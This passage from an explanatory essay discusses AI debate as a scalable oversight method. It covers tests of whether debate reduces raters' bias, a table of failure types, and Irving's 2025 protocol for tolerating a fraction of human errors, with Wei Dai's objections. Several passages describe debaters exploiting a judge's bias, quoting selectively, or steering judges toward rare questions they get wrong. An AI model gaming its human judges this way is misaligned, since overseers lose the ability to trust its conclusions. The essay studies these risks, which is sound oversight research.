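Researchers can also test whether help improves value judgments without knowing the right answers, by checking whether it makes people less sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to the experiment with white-sounding and black-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants an employer should call back, but most people agree that the name shouldn't decide it. The gap in callbacks between the two groups might shrink if arguments based on the name sounded obviously racist once spelled out. A researcher could test the disease problem similarly by holding debates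 under both wordings and comparing the verdicts. A smaller gap would mean that debate had removed some bias, though the verdicts could still be wrong.

### Which failures could each kind of help fix?

| Failure | Arguments from both sides | Research | More time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | An opponent can name the bias, but a debater can also exploit it | Can strengthen the rater's first impression | Gives her a chance to notice, but may change nothing |
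| Lack of knowledge | Can supply the missing fact, if she has a way to check it | Can supply it, if she knows what to look for | Doesn't help unless she uses it to find out |
| Limited thinking power | Can point her to the step that matters | Helps if somebody has already worked out the answer | Helps if the question is small enough |
| Correctness depends on the community | Can report what residents think | Can find out what residents think | Doesn't help unless she uses it to ask them |

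The case for more time is strongest when the rater has all the information she needs. Michael and colleagues took their questions from a collection in which most people who saw the story for only 45 seconds chose the wrong answer, while everyone with unlimited time chose the right one. The questions were chosen for this property, so they don't show how often more time helps, but they do show that it is sometimes enough. More time did little to reduce bias among the philosophers who had to reflect on the trolley cases, since the order of the cases still affected their judgments.

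Arguments are the only kind of help in the table that might address all four failures, but they are the easiest to misuse. A debater who tells an outsider what people in Ashby expect of a trustee can choose which residents to quote. And if the residents' rule is unjust, a judge who knows exactly what it is still has to decide whether to follow it.

### Tolerating a few errors

In 2025, Irving proposed a way to make debate safe even if the people it relies on are sometimes systematically wrong. Debate breaks a long argument into many small questions that a person can answer. Irving assumes that people answer at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) of these questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones.

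His protocol has two debaters, Alice, who tries to show that a statement is true, and Bob, who tries to refute her. Bob chooses a rule $R$ that marks some questions. Whenever the debate depends on a person's answer to a marked question $x$, written $R(x)=1$, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes. The only limit is that he can't mark more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all questions:

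$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big(R(x) = 1\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, or how likely each one is to come up. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only when she has an argument that holds up under any set of errors of this size. The real errors are one such set, so they can't be the reason she won.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2%, and Alice has three arguments for her statement, each relying on a different kind of question that makes up 1% of the total. Bob can overwrite the answers to two kinds, but the third argument still stands. If she had only one such argument, Bob would defeat it even if every answer in it were correct, so protecting against false conclusions also stops the protocol from reaching some true ones.

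Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, because it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether he would reject a given question. The developer can put a random sample of questions to Cliff to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to plan his objections before the debate began, and Irving didn't yet know how to avoid this.

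A deeper difficulty is that the fraction of questions people answer correctly depends on which questions are counted. People might be right about 99.9% of the questions they ordinarily meet. Debaters trained to win could learn to ask mostly strange questions from the remaining 0.1%, much as the program that beat KataGo learned to steer it into positions that hardly ever arise in normal games. People would then be wrong most of the time, even though they were right about nearly all ordinary questions. A developer could instead record the questions that trained debaters ask and define the fraction over those, but she would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

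Irving had said that experiments should be able to verify any assumptions about people. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, asked how anybody could verify $\varepsilon$. An experimenter needs to know the right answers to count people's errors, and nobody knows them for many of the questions that matter. Another worry in the same discussion was that the questions relevant to any one dispute may be a tiny share of all possible questions. Bob could then overwrite the answers to all the relevant ones without reaching his limit, and Alice could win only if she could prove her case without relying on people.

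Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on a team of experts with plenty of time, and can use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. This could work for mistakes due to ignorance or haste. If the team disagreed with ordinary judges about three medical questions in 100, and the team was right, $\varepsilon$ would be at least 3%. The comparison wouldn't reveal a prejudice that the team shares with everyone else. On a question about how to weigh riders against coverage, the team might answer differently only because it has different values.

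Irving also suggested that a developer could choose $\varepsilon$ by raising it until the system could no longer do useful work, then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the system can tolerate while remaining useful, which may be smaller than the rate at which people are actually wrong.
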